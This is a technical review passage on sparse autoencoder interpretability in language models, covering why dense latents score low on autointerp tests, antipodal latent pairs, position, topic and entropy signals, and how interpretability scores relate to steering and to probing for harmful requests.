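Smith and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The unweighted average interpretability scores showed no clear pattern, but the frequency-weighted average fell as L0 rose for nearly all the SAEs. The exceptions were JumpReLU SAEs with a modified penalty that targets frequent latents. Their weighted scores rose with L0 beyond a certain point, and Smith and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

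The weighted score can fall even if no latent becomes harder to describe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dense latents always score 0.3 and the rest always score 0.8. In one SAE, 10 of the 50 latents active on an average token are dense, which gives a weighted score of 0.70. In another, 35 of 100 are dense, and the weighted score is 0.63. The unweighted average is about 0.8 in both.

A lower L0 probably raises the weighted score partly by removing the latents that score worst, because Smith and colleagues' more frequent latents scored lower at every level of sparsity. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the share of latents firing on more than 10% of tokens drops close to zero in their sparsest SAEs.

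Greater sparsity may also make the remaining latents easier to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that latents above the 10% threshold tend to be less interpretable, but become more interpretable as the SAE becomes sparser. If so, a change in the mix of latents does not fully explain the higher scores.

The main interpretability tests in the JumpReLU paper support the claim that JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs are about equally interpretable for typical latents, but leave open how their frequently active, or dense, latents compare. Five people judged whether each of 405 latents mostly had a single meaning. The latents came from 81 SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, with L0 near 20, 75 or 150, and the ratings were similar for all three designs. But dense latents are so rare that a random sample of 405 would contain fewer than one on average. The automated test covered many more latents, 1,000 from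 each of 154 SAEs, but the published averages combine SAEs with very different L0.

A study of a protein model provides limited evidence that agrees with the work on language models. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a TopK SAE on Boltz-1, an open-source model that predicts protein structures. In an early comparison, they found that almost none of the frequently firing latents they examined were clearly interpretable. They mention this when explaining how they chose a later sample, and give no figures.

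The later sample came from latents that fire less often, between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency. Even in this sample, only 17 of 141 latents (12%) reached 50% accuracy on the intruder test, where chance is 20%. The experiment is hard to generalise from because the SAE has only 2,048 latents and 256 of them are active at a time. The average latent is therefore active on 12.5% of amino acids in the protein chain, a far higher rate than in almost any language-model SAE.

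The language model's judgments of the latents also depended mostly on which amino acid they fired on. A simple rule that compared only the amino acids in the five passages picked the intruder 36% of the time, and the language model did so 34% of the time. Proteins are made of 20 standard amino acids, so each accounts for 5% of the chain on average. A latent active on much more than 5% of the chain would usually have to respond to several amino acids, so it would look inconsistent when judged this way, even if it tracks a real property such as a bend in the protein.

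In the JumpReLU SAEs with the modified penalty, Smith and colleagues found frequently firing latents with good scores at every sparsity level. Dense latents scored low on average in their results, but some of them can still have clear meanings.

### Higher scores and usefulness

Even if sparser SAEs score higher, choosing the sparsest one that still reconstructs reasonably well makes sense only if the score reflects the SAE's intended use. Several tests suggest that the best L0 for other purposes is higher.

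Interpretability scores contrast most clearly with probing results. Balagansky and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B received higher interpretability scores at an L0 of 32 than at 128. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested SAEs of the same design on the same model, with half as many latents, and found that probing performance peaked at an L0 of about 200. A latent that mixes correlated features because L0 is too low can still fire predictably, so its autointerp score may not reflect the problem.

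Wang and colleagues ran other tests from SAEBench on their 90 SAEs. One measures whether an SAE separates different attributes of the same thing, such as a city's country and its language. Another measures whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant clue. Scores on both tests generally improved at moderate L0, where the autointerp scores were already declining. On Qwen2.5 3B, the gains became less reliable at the highest L0.

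For L1 SAEs, Cunningham and colleagues tested several values of λ by editing the activations of Pythia-410M. They used pairs of sentences in which Alice gives a snack to either Bob or Vanessa. They copied latent activations from one sentence into the other, a few at a time, until the model's predictions came close to those for the first sentence. With an L1 penalty, this took fewer latents than PCA directions, but the advantage disappeared at λ = 0. SAEs with a larger λ reconstructed the activations less accurately and could not match the target predictions as closely. The best λ for this task therefore depends on whether the goal is a short list of latents or a precise edit.

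The JumpReLU paper also measures how much each active latent affects the model's score for the correct next word. As L0 rose, this influence became more evenly spread over the active latents, especially in TopK SAEs. At a higher L0, then, more latents are active and an explanation of a prediction would have to mention a larger share of them. This supports a low L0 without relying on autointerp scores, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn against using the measurement to judge the latents' quality.

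#### Steering

Wang and colleagues mainly asked whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a latent's decoder direction to its activations. They steered the model with 100 latents from each SAE while it answered general instructions. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the latent's concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Average scores were low, between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2 on the three models.

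They compared every pair of SAEs and checked whether the one with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score. Kendall's τ summarises the result. It is 1 if the two rankings always agree, −1 if they always disagree and 0 if they agree half the time. Over all 90 SAEs it was 0.30, so the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs. Among SAEs with similar L0, the agreement depended on how sparse they were:

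| L0 | Kendall's τ | Pairs in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row compares only 15 SAEs, and only the result at an L0 of 50 is statistically significant. The SAEs within a row differ in design and language model, so the table does not show the effect of making a given SAE sparser. Comparing SAEs of the same design comes closer to showing this effect. For the 18 L1 SAEs, τ was 0.36 (p = 0.04), and for the Gated SAEs it was −0.20 (p = 0.26). These figures still combine SAEs from three language models, so some of the agreement could reflect differences between the models.

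The method also builds in some agreement between interpretability and steering scores, because the judge checks the steered text for the concept in the latent's own generated description. If the description is wrong, the latent gets a low interpretability score and the judge looks for the wrong concept, so a latent that reliably steers the model towards something else could still get a steering score of zero.

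Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next word when amplified. Choosing the best-performing group of these latents for each SAE more than doubled the average steering score on all three models. An SAE's interpretability score had almost no correlation with its percentage gain from this selection (τ = −0.07). Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the latents that steer best.

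The percentage gain alone cannot show this, because it depends on the starting score. If one SAE improves from 0.1 to 0.3 and another from 0.2 to 0.4, the first gains 200% and the second 100%, but the second still steers better. More interpretable SAEs could therefore remain better at steering after selection without having larger percentage gains. The result does show that choosing the right latents matters more for steering than choosing the SAE with the highest interpretability score.

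#### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAE latents could detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals). They trained classifiers on some datasets and jailbreaks and tested them on others. A linear probe on the model's full activations was almost perfect on the new data, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best single latent did much worse and did not fit even the training data. Classifiers that combined several latents fit the training data but still did worse than the linear probe on new data.

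The SAE also lost some of the relevant information. On new data, a linear probe on its reconstructions had an AUROC about 0.05 lower than a probe on the original activations. For this task, a latent with a convincing label would be a poor substitute for a direction trained to detect the property.

Smith and colleagues also found that an SAE can become more useful while becoming less interpretable. They fine-tuned existing SAEs on conversations, which improved the detection of harmful requests, particularly for SAEs with low L0. In some runs, they first replaced a share of the latents with new, randomly initialized ones. These SAEs still detected harmful requests better than the originals, but their frequency-weighted autointerp scores were sometimes lower. Smith and colleagues suggest that the new latents had too little training to become as clear as the ones they replaced, which had raised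 the score without helping with the task.

In the protein study, Jedryszek and Crook found a similar case in a single latent. It scored only 42% on the intruder test, below their threshold of 50%, so keeping only the latents that passed would have discarded it. But when they compared its firings with a database of known protein sites, it fired several times more often at zinc-binding sites than elsewhere, even among the two amino acids that most often bind zinc.

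## What dense latents represent

Low interpretability scores are consistent with two explanations of dense latents. The latents could be training artifacts that fire on a large share of text but correspond to nothing in particular in the language model. Or the model's activations could contain signals that are present on most text, such as a token's position in its sentence, which the SAE needs dense latents to reconstruct. The difference matters because removing dense latents would improve an SAE if they are artifacts, but would hide something the model represents if they reflect real signals. Stolfo, Wu and Sachan (2025), in *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, described the question as open but favored the second explanation. All three then joined Sun and colleagues to test the question directly.

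### Removing the dense directions and retraining

The test began with a TopK SAE trained on the residual stream at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. Sun and colleagues found the subspace that the SAE's dense latents span and removed it from the activations. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, the activation vector x becomes

$$x' = x - UU^{\top}x.$$

They then trained a new SAE on these reduced activations. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents. They did this for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, using a billion tokens of web text.

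SAEs trained on data without the dense directions learned very few dense latents at either width. In the control, where those directions were still present, the SAE learned them as before. This suggests that dense latents depend on the data. If training produced them whatever the data, they should have reappeared in the remaining directions, since k still fixed the total of the firing frequencies and so left room for them.

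The experiment rules out the simplest version of the artefact hypothesis, in which dense latents arise regardless of what the activations contain, but it doesn't show that the language model has dense features. Suppose 50 features each occur independently on 1% of tokens, and their directions all share a small common component. At least one of them is present on about 40% of tokens (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), so a latent along the common component would be dense. Removing that component would permanently remove the latent, even though every feature was sparse. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind.

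The control removes the same number of sparse latents, but this probably takes away much less of the activations, because some dense latents lie along the directions in which activations vary most. A control that removed equally large but sparser signals would show more clearly whether frequency, rather than size, is what matters.

An earlier workshop paper by Sun and others, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points learned dense latents that spanned nearly the same subspace, although the individual latents differed. This supports the view that the subspace is a property of the model's activations, but it also makes labels for individual latents less reliable. If two signals are both present on most tokens, many pairs of directions in their plane reconstruct them equally well, and training for sparsity does little to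 favor the pair that matches the signals.

### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Many dense latents have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score, which compares a latent's encoder and decoder directions with those of every other latent:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \mathrm{sim}\!\left(W_e^{(i)}, W_e^{(j)}\right)\cdot \mathrm{sim}\!\left(W_d^{(i)}, W_d^{(j)}\right)$$

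Here sim is the cosine similarity. If two latents have an encoder similarity of −0.95 and a decoder similarity of −0.97, the product of the two similarities is 0.92. Two nearly identical latents would also have a product close to 1, but Sun and colleagues checked for such duplicates and found none.

The score rises strongly with firing frequency. Most dense latents score above 0.9, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. The same trend appeared in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and at different layers.

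A pair of opposite latents can encode a single number that can be positive or negative. An SAE's activations cannot be negative, so one latent fires when the number is above some middle value and the other when it is below. According to the workshop paper, the two never fire on the same token.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives this behavior from the L1 penalty. Consider a signal along a single direction and a penalty so weak that the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly. The SAE can choose its offset freely, and the L1 cost is the total distance of the data from that offset. Two sets of five tokens show how the best choice depends on the data:

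| Signal on five tokens | Offset | Latent for values above the offset | Latent for values below | Total L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | not needed | 10 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 6 |
| 0, 0, 0, 2, 4 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 4 | not needed | 6 |
| 0, 0, 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 8 |

The median gives the lowest total L1 penalty. If a signal is zero on more than half of tokens and otherwise positive, its median is zero and one latent is enough. If it varies across most tokens, its values fall on both sides of the median, and the SAE needs one latent for those above and another for those below. Dorrell proves that two latents are always sufficient, even if a few tokens have extreme values.

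At most half of the data can lie on either side of a median, so neither latent should fire on more than 50% of tokens. This matches the usual range of 10% to 50% for dense latents. The workshop paper also found that dense latents are unusually similar in direction to the SAE's offset. This may be because the offset has to include the median of a dense signal, whereas the median of a sparse feature is zero.

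Dorrell's result applies to an ideal L1 dictionary without the limits of a real encoder, and the SAEs in which Sun and colleagues found pairs have no L1 penalty. In the first example, a penalty on the number of active latents wouldn't favor either offset, because both offsets leave a latent active on four of the five tokens. But many signals cluster around a middle value. If the offset is set near that value, the SAE can leave both latents inactive on most tokens and lose little accuracy, so a penalty on the count, or a fixed k, can also favor pairs.

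Dorrell also notes that the pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative activations. The pairing therefore results from the SAE's design, even if the signal the pair encodes is real.

The two latents in a pair may not have opposite meanings, such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) tested for opposite meanings in latents in general. They trained an SAE whose latents can be positive or negative on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. Between 4% and 77% of latents used both signs, depending on the model, the SAE's width and the part of the model it was trained on. Raters who judged the two sides without knowing which SAE they came from rarely found an opposition they could name, in this SAE or in the other designs compared. Wieciech and colleagues caution that one direction can carry two unrelated signals, one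 on each side.

Some SAEs have latents that are far denser than any of this predicts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a JumpReLU SAE on a Pythia model in which 10.18% of latents fire on more than 90% of tokens. Those latents alone make L0 at least 9% of the dictionary's width, which in a dictionary of 10,000 latents means an average of more than 900 active per token. This was the most extreme SAE in the evaluation, and its density looks more like a failure of sparsity training than an accurate representation of dense signals.

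### Dense latents with an explanation

To find out what dense latents track, Sun and colleagues examined Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, with about 16,000 latents each, at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They looked for patterns and then wrote an automated test for each one. Four of the resulting classes are fairly easy to describe:

| Class | What the test measures | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation between the signal along the latent's direction and the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
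| Next initial letter | Share of the 100 tokens the latent most promotes, or most suppresses, that start with the same character | At least 90% |
| Meaningful words | How well the token's part of speech predicts whether the latent fires (AUROC) | Above 0.75 |
| First principal component | Cosine similarity with the direction in which activations vary most | Above 0.75 |

Another class of dense latents seems to follow whatever topic a text is about, and a further class is linked to the uncertainty of the model's predictions.

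#### Position

To test whether dense latents track position, Sun and colleagues used 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. They measured the activation vector's projection onto each latent's decoder direction instead of the latent's own activation, because the direction might carry information about position even when the latent is below its threshold. One group of latents tracks the distance from the start of a sentence, another from the start of a paragraph, and a third from the start of the text.

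A position signal is useful on every token. For example, the length of the sentence so far helps predict a full stop. One paragraph latent did not respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted, which suggests that it tracks real paragraph boundaries and not just the line-break character.

The cut-off of 0.4 is fairly lenient, because a rank correlation of that size accounts for only 16% of the variation in ranks. A latent can meet it and still respond mainly to other things. Sentence and paragraph latents are also hard to tell apart, because a new paragraph usually starts a new sentence. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of these latents may mix the two signals.

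#### The next token's first letter

These latents affect the next token, unlike the letter latents in the absorption experiments, which respond to the current word. Sun and colleagues calculated how much each decoder direction raises or lowers the model's score for every token in its vocabulary. At layer 25, 114 latents met the 90% criterion. Of these, 21 were dense, making up about a fifth of all dense latents at that layer.

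One dense latent fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 output tokens it affects most start with R. Far fewer than 16% of English words start with R, so the latent must often fire when the next word starts with another letter. The label "starts with R" therefore describes the latent's effect on the prediction, and someone who looked only at the text where the latent fires might not arrive at that label.

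The other 93 letter latents are not dense. Some affect longer prefixes, such as a latent for "br" that fires on 0.6% of tokens. Sun and colleagues attribute this range to feature splitting. Among letter latents, the 10% density threshold separates latents that play the same role at different levels of detail.

#### Meaningful words

Sun and colleagues ran the SAEs on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts with a part-of-speech label on every word. Single categories such as verbs or prepositions mostly predicted poorly when dense latents fired. A combined category of "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) predicted firing with an AUROC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers.

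Since the category and the firing are both yes-or-no variables, this AUROC is the average of two percentages. A latent would score 0.8 if, for example, 80% of the tokens on which it fires are meaningful words and 80% of the tokens on which it is silent are not. That score is well above chance but leaves many exceptions. The researchers chose this category after narrower ones failed, which may explain part of the fit.

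Two latents with opposite directions can fire on different words without having opposite meanings. In one such pair at layer 2, one latent fires on words with a lot of content, and the other fires on proper nouns and on function words such as "the" and "in".

#### The first principal component

Sun and colleagues found that dense latents are only partly explained by the need to reconstruct the directions with the most variance, which reduces the error most. One antipodal pair of dense latents usually reconstructs most of the first principal component, but the others lie mostly outside the span of the top five.

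The interpretation of this class is the least well supported. The test locates each latent in activation space but does not establish what its direction means, and these latents are generally hard to interpret from the text on which they fire.

Sun and colleagues describe all the cut-offs as reasonable choices for illustration. A few latents pass two tests, and the researchers assign each of these to the class whose test they trust more. All the classes combined explain fewer than half of the dense latents.

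### How dense latents change across layers

Dense latents represent different things in different layers. Latents for meaningful words, sentence position and paragraph position are most common in the early layers, and the two position groups are prominent before layer 10. Latents that track distance from the start of the text appear throughout the model. In the middle layers, more of the dense latents track the topic of the text. Latents for letters become dense only at the last layer, where the model converts its internal state into a prediction.

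The share of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. It also rises briefly in layers 0 to 4, mostly because of part-of-speech latents whose firing rate is just above the threshold. The early increases disappear when the threshold is 20% or 30%, so Sun and colleagues attribute them to variation between SAE training runs.

They also compared the subspaces that dense latents span at different layers, this time using latents that fire on more than 20% of tokens. They measured the angles between each pair of subspaces, from 0° for a shared direction to 90° for perpendicular ones. Layers 0 to 4 share much of one dense subspace, and layers 10 to 22 share much of another. The subspaces in the last few layers differ from all the earlier ones.

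As a baseline, Sun and colleagues took 100 random non-dense latents from each layer and found angles near 90° throughout. This is a weak comparison, because two random samples of 100 from 16,000 latents would rarely contain the same features even if every feature persisted from layer to layer. The three groups of layers are better evidence, because they match the changes in what the latents represent.

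### Dense latents in a transcoder

In a short, informal study of dense latents in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025), Brian Chen and Joshua Batson inspected the ten most frequently active latents in a different kind of dictionary, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a plausible interpretation for six. Most of the interpretations concern grammar or how text is divided into tokens. One latent responds to content words, much like the meaningful-word latents in Gemma, and others respond to commas, line breaks or places where a sentence could end.

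Chen and Batson were surprised to find interpretable dense latents. With 30 million latents, they would have expected feature splitting to break each dense latent into many rarer ones. Because these ten remained dense, they suspect that all of them have an interpretable role, including the four they could not explain. This is a reason to keep studying those four, but only weak evidence that they are interpretable, since a mixture of many signals might also be hard to split.

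A transcoder predicts the output of an MLP, the part of a language model's layer that contains its neurons, from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Each transcoder latent therefore represents a piece of computation, with an input that activates it and an effect on the output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

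Chen and Batson found no antipodal pairs. The latents for content words, line breaks and commas had similar output directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.5. The two latents with the most nearly opposite meanings, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it could, had a similarity of only −0.14.

This does not contradict the results for SAEs. Suppose a signal v can be positive or negative, and an MLP layer writes its absolute value, |v|, along a direction d. An SAE that reconstructs v needs two latents that write in opposite directions. A transcoder also needs two latents, one for positive v and one for negative v, but both have to write along d. As Chen and Batson point out, there is no logical reason for opposite representations to have opposite effects. The comparison does show that some dense latents with clear meanings lack the pairing found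 in SAEs.

### Errors that persist on the same tokens

Dense signals might also show up in what SAEs fail to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues found that error falls as SAEs become wider but seems to approach a level above zero. They speculated that activations contain some denser structure that a sparse dictionary cannot capture.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remaining error token by token. Using SAEs of different widths on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with an L0 of about 60, they predicted a larger SAE's error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error on that token by a constant. This worked well, though less well for SAEs further apart in width, so the larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as the smaller ones.

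Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, adds that these tokens also remain largely the same across sparsity levels, and takes this as a hint that SAEs systematically miss certain subspaces, which may contain "inherently dense features".

Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the SAE's error vectors. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the errors, depending on the SAE. It would explain almost none if the errors were random, so there must be directions that the SAE mostly fails to reconstruct. Many of these directions probably belong to rare features that a wider SAE would learn, but some of the linearly predictable error remained when the researchers extrapolated the trend to very large SAEs.

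Persistent SAE error is indirectly linked to dense latents. Engels and colleagues model activations as a sum of sparse features and a dense remainder, which could be noise or anything else that a small set of directions can't represent. The dense latents in Gemma are nearly the opposite, because they span a small subspace that SAEs do learn. A simpler explanation for persistent error is that some tokens may have more active features than others, and an SAE that allows about 60 active latents would do worst on those tokens at any width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence that commonly used SAEs are too sparse makes this plausible.

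## Why many dense latents are hard to label

A label usually names one property shared by the tokens a latent fires on. This can fail even when the latent tracks something real. Its meaning may change from document to document, or it may respond to the model's own uncertainty, which a reader cannot see in the text. The latent may also mix several signals or add up many largely unrelated sparse features.

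### Topics that change from document to document

In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found dense latents that fire on long, unbroken stretches of text. Many belong to antipodal pairs, and activity often switches from one latent in the pair to the other when the subject changes. One pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

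The researchers asked a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to describe one latent of this pair from five examples at a time. When all five came from the same document, the descriptions were often specific, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet. When the examples came from different documents, the descriptions were as vague as "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". Some loss of detail is normal for any latent, because a description based on one document can overfit it. But standard autointerp methods draw examples from many documents, so they will tend to produce vague descriptions of these latents.

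Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents. They suggest that the direction works like a register, a slot that holds whichever topic is currently active, with the document determining what the topics are. They tested this by steering:

1. They gave Gemma at least 400 tokens of a document and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair fired.
2. They let Gemma continue the text, and asked Gemini whether the continuation was more like the first latent's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.
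3. They removed the pair's direction from the activations, added a fixed amount of one latent's direction, and repeated the generation and the judgement.

For two of the pairs, 76.5% and 81.5% of the verdict changes under steering were towards the chosen latent. If steering had no effect on the topic, about half of the changes would be in that direction by chance.

They then repeated the judgements using phrases from other documents. Across eleven of the best-performing pairs, 2.4% to 5.1% of verdicts were "unclear" with phrases from the same document, compared with 53% to 80% with phrases from other documents.

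A register would produce this result, but so would a general property that nobody has named. Suppose one latent marks the main subject of a passage and its partner marks background information. Steering towards the first latent in the casino document would produce text about the casino. That text would not resemble phrases about healthcare, so Gemini would probably answer "unclear" even though the latent meant the same thing in both documents. The experiment therefore suggests that the latent does not represent a fixed, concrete topic, but it cannot distinguish a register from an abstract property. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, and lean towards the register because steering brought up specific ideas from the document. Running the same test on latents with a known abstract meaning would show how often Gemini recognises such a meaning across topics.

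### Signals that the unembedding ignores

A language model multiplies its final activation vector by the unembedding matrix to give each token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Some directions in activation space hardly affect any logit. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) found about a dozen such directions in the 768-dimensional activation space of GPT-2 Small.

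These directions can still affect the prediction, because the model rescales the activation vector to a standard length just before the unembedding. Suppose the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 3, and the leading token is 2 logits ahead of its only rival, which gives it a probability of 88%. If a neuron adds a component of length 4 in one of these directions, the vector's length rises from 3 to 5. After rescaling, the part that affects the logits is three fifths as large as before, so the lead shrinks to 1.2 logits and the probability falls to 77%, though the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

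Stolfo and colleagues identified neurons in the final layer that work this way. They call them entropy neurons, after the entropy of the prediction, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average, first letting the normalisation scale change and then holding it fixed. Fixing the scale removed a substantial part of the effect on the model's loss for six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons.

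*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this mechanism with a version of GPT-2 Medium that has no normalisation. In the original model, disabling the top three entropy neurons lowered the entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without normalisation, neither changed.

Sun and colleagues looked for SAE latents that read from these ignored directions. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they selected latents with more than a fifth of their encoder direction's length in the ten directions that affect the logits least. Only about 65 latents (0.4%) qualified, but three quarters of them were dense, and these made up 40% of all dense latents in that SAE. The cut-off is lenient, since a latent that just meets it has 96% of its encoder direction's squared length outside this subspace.

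To test what these "nullspace" latents do, the researchers took those with an alignment above 0.3 and removed the information along each latent's direction from the activations. For some latents, this shifted the entropy of Gemma's predictions far more than it did for 50 random latents. The combined activation of one antipodal pair closely followed the entropy. Removing it made the predictions more confident, and this effect shrank considerably when the researchers froze the normalisation. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy. The figure of 40% therefore describes the latents' directions, and the share that regulates confidence must be smaller. Sun and colleagues speculate that some of the others carry a signal for attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) connects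 attention sinks with the same subspace.

The antipodal pair that tracks entropy could have a simple label, such as "the model is unsure what comes next", but the usual methods are unlikely to find it. The text on which nullspace latents fire has no obvious theme, and the tokens they promote are mostly strings that the model rarely saw in training. Even with the right label, a scoring model would have to guess how uncertain Gemma was at each token.

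### Directions that mix several signals

A sparsity penalty is good at picking out the directions of sparse signals, but much worse for dense ones. Suppose two independent signals lie along perpendicular directions. An SAE can align its latents with the signals, or rotate them by 45 degrees so that each direction carries an equal mix of both. Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the L1 penalty decides between them. If antipodal pairs represent negative values, the cost on each token is the sum of the absolute values along the two directions. The table gives the average:

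| The two signals | Aligned latents | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Take turns, with exactly one present at strength 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Each present on 10% of tokens, at +1 or −1 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Each present on 50% of tokens, at +1 or −1 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Both always present, with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Both always present, spread evenly over a range | 1.73 | 1.63 |

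The independent signals in the second and third rows show how the preference for the right directions fades. If each is present with probability p, aligned latents cost 2p on average. Rotated latents cost √2 whenever at least one signal is present, because if both are present their sum lies entirely along one of the rotated directions. The average cost is then

$$\sqrt{2}\,\bigl(1-(1-p)^2\bigr) = \sqrt{2}\,p(2-p).$$

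Rotation raises the expected L1 penalty by 34% when each feature is active with probability p = 0.1, but by only 6% when p = 0.5. Above p ≈ 0.59, the rotated latents have a lower penalty than the unrotated ones.

The last two rows use signals with a standard deviation of 1. For Gaussian signals, the L1 penalty is 2√(2/π) ≈ 1.60 at every angle. For signals spread evenly over a range, the penalty is slightly lower for the mixed directions. Position in a text of fixed length would be such a signal if the model stored it on a linear scale. TopK training gives even less guidance, because two signals that are both present require two active latents at almost any rotation.

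As Forré (2026) explains in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, rotating independent Gaussian signals with equal spread leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so no method, L1 or otherwise, can recover the original directions from the activations alone. If the signals are independent and non-Gaussian, independent component analysis can recover the directions, apart from their order, scale and sign. It could therefore find dense signals of this kind that sparsity training mixes together.

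A latent halfway between two equally strong signals is hard to label because each signal accounts for only half of the variation along the latent's direction. Sun and colleagues warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the model's own features. This would explain why, in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, different training runs produced nearly the same dense subspace but different latents within it. In Anthropic's study of dense transcoder latents, Chen and Batson similarly suggest that the latents they could not interpret may each cover part of a subspace that would be easier to interpret as a whole.

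In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reproduced this kind of ambiguity with artificial data. They gave 80 features generic directions in a 32-dimensional space and placed another 20 in a single plane. TopK SAEs with different random starting points recovered the 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 in the plane had a close match in only about a quarter of the other runs. The features in this test were sparse, so it shows that crowding can make directions ambiguous even when features are sparse. In GPT-2, the latents that failed to reappear also shared a reproducible subspace. They fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable latents, so the study is only an analogy for dense latents.

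The same study found that L1 SAEs were much more consistent from run to run than TopK SAEs. At an L0 of about 60, only 0.3% of L1 latents were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5% of other runs, compared with 9.8% of TopK latents. The L1 SAE explained less of the variance (83% against 89%). An L1 penalty may favor particular directions where TopK does not, but consistency does not show that the model itself uses those directions. With evenly spread signals, for instance, L1 would consistently favor the mixed directions.

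Arbitrary directions may explain some dense latents, but other causes seem to matter too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that only 30% of the latents in an SAE with 131,000 latents were shared across starting points. If arbitrary directions were the main reason for bad labels, frequent latents that reappear across runs should be easier to label than those that don't, but the available evidence does not support this. When the research group EleutherAI compared two smaller SAEs, latents with low detection scores fired more often whether or not they had a close match in the other run. In the protein model Boltz-1, Jedryszek and Crook compared the most and least stable latents at matched firing frequencies and found no difference in interpretability, because almost none of the frequent latents in either group were clearly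 interpretable.

### Features with several dimensions

Some concepts may not split into separate directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week around a circle in calendar order. The paper calls a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to answer questions such as which day is two days from Monday. In early layers, changing only the position on the circle, with the rest of the activation set to its average, affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

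The weekday circle does not itself produce dense latents. If the seven days are points on a circle of radius 1, the average L1 penalty per day name is 1.27 with two perpendicular axes and 1 with a separate latent for each day. The penalty therefore favors seven latents, which fire rarely and are easy to label. However, a circular quantity that is present on every token can produce dense latents. If eight latents each covered one eighth of the circle, and the values were evenly spread, each latent would fire on at least 12.5% of tokens. A person would have to discover the circle before they could label any of these latents properly.

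Bhalla and colleagues warn that examining such latents one at a time can reveal no meaning or suggest a false one. They propose grouping latents by their firing patterns, using a statistical model that separates how often each latent fires from whether pairs fire together more or less than expected. On Llama 3.1 8B, this recovered groups for temperature, colours, political bias and, unexpectedly, uncertainty in scientific measurements. The method may work less well for dense latents, because a latent that fires almost everywhere has only weak links to any particular group.

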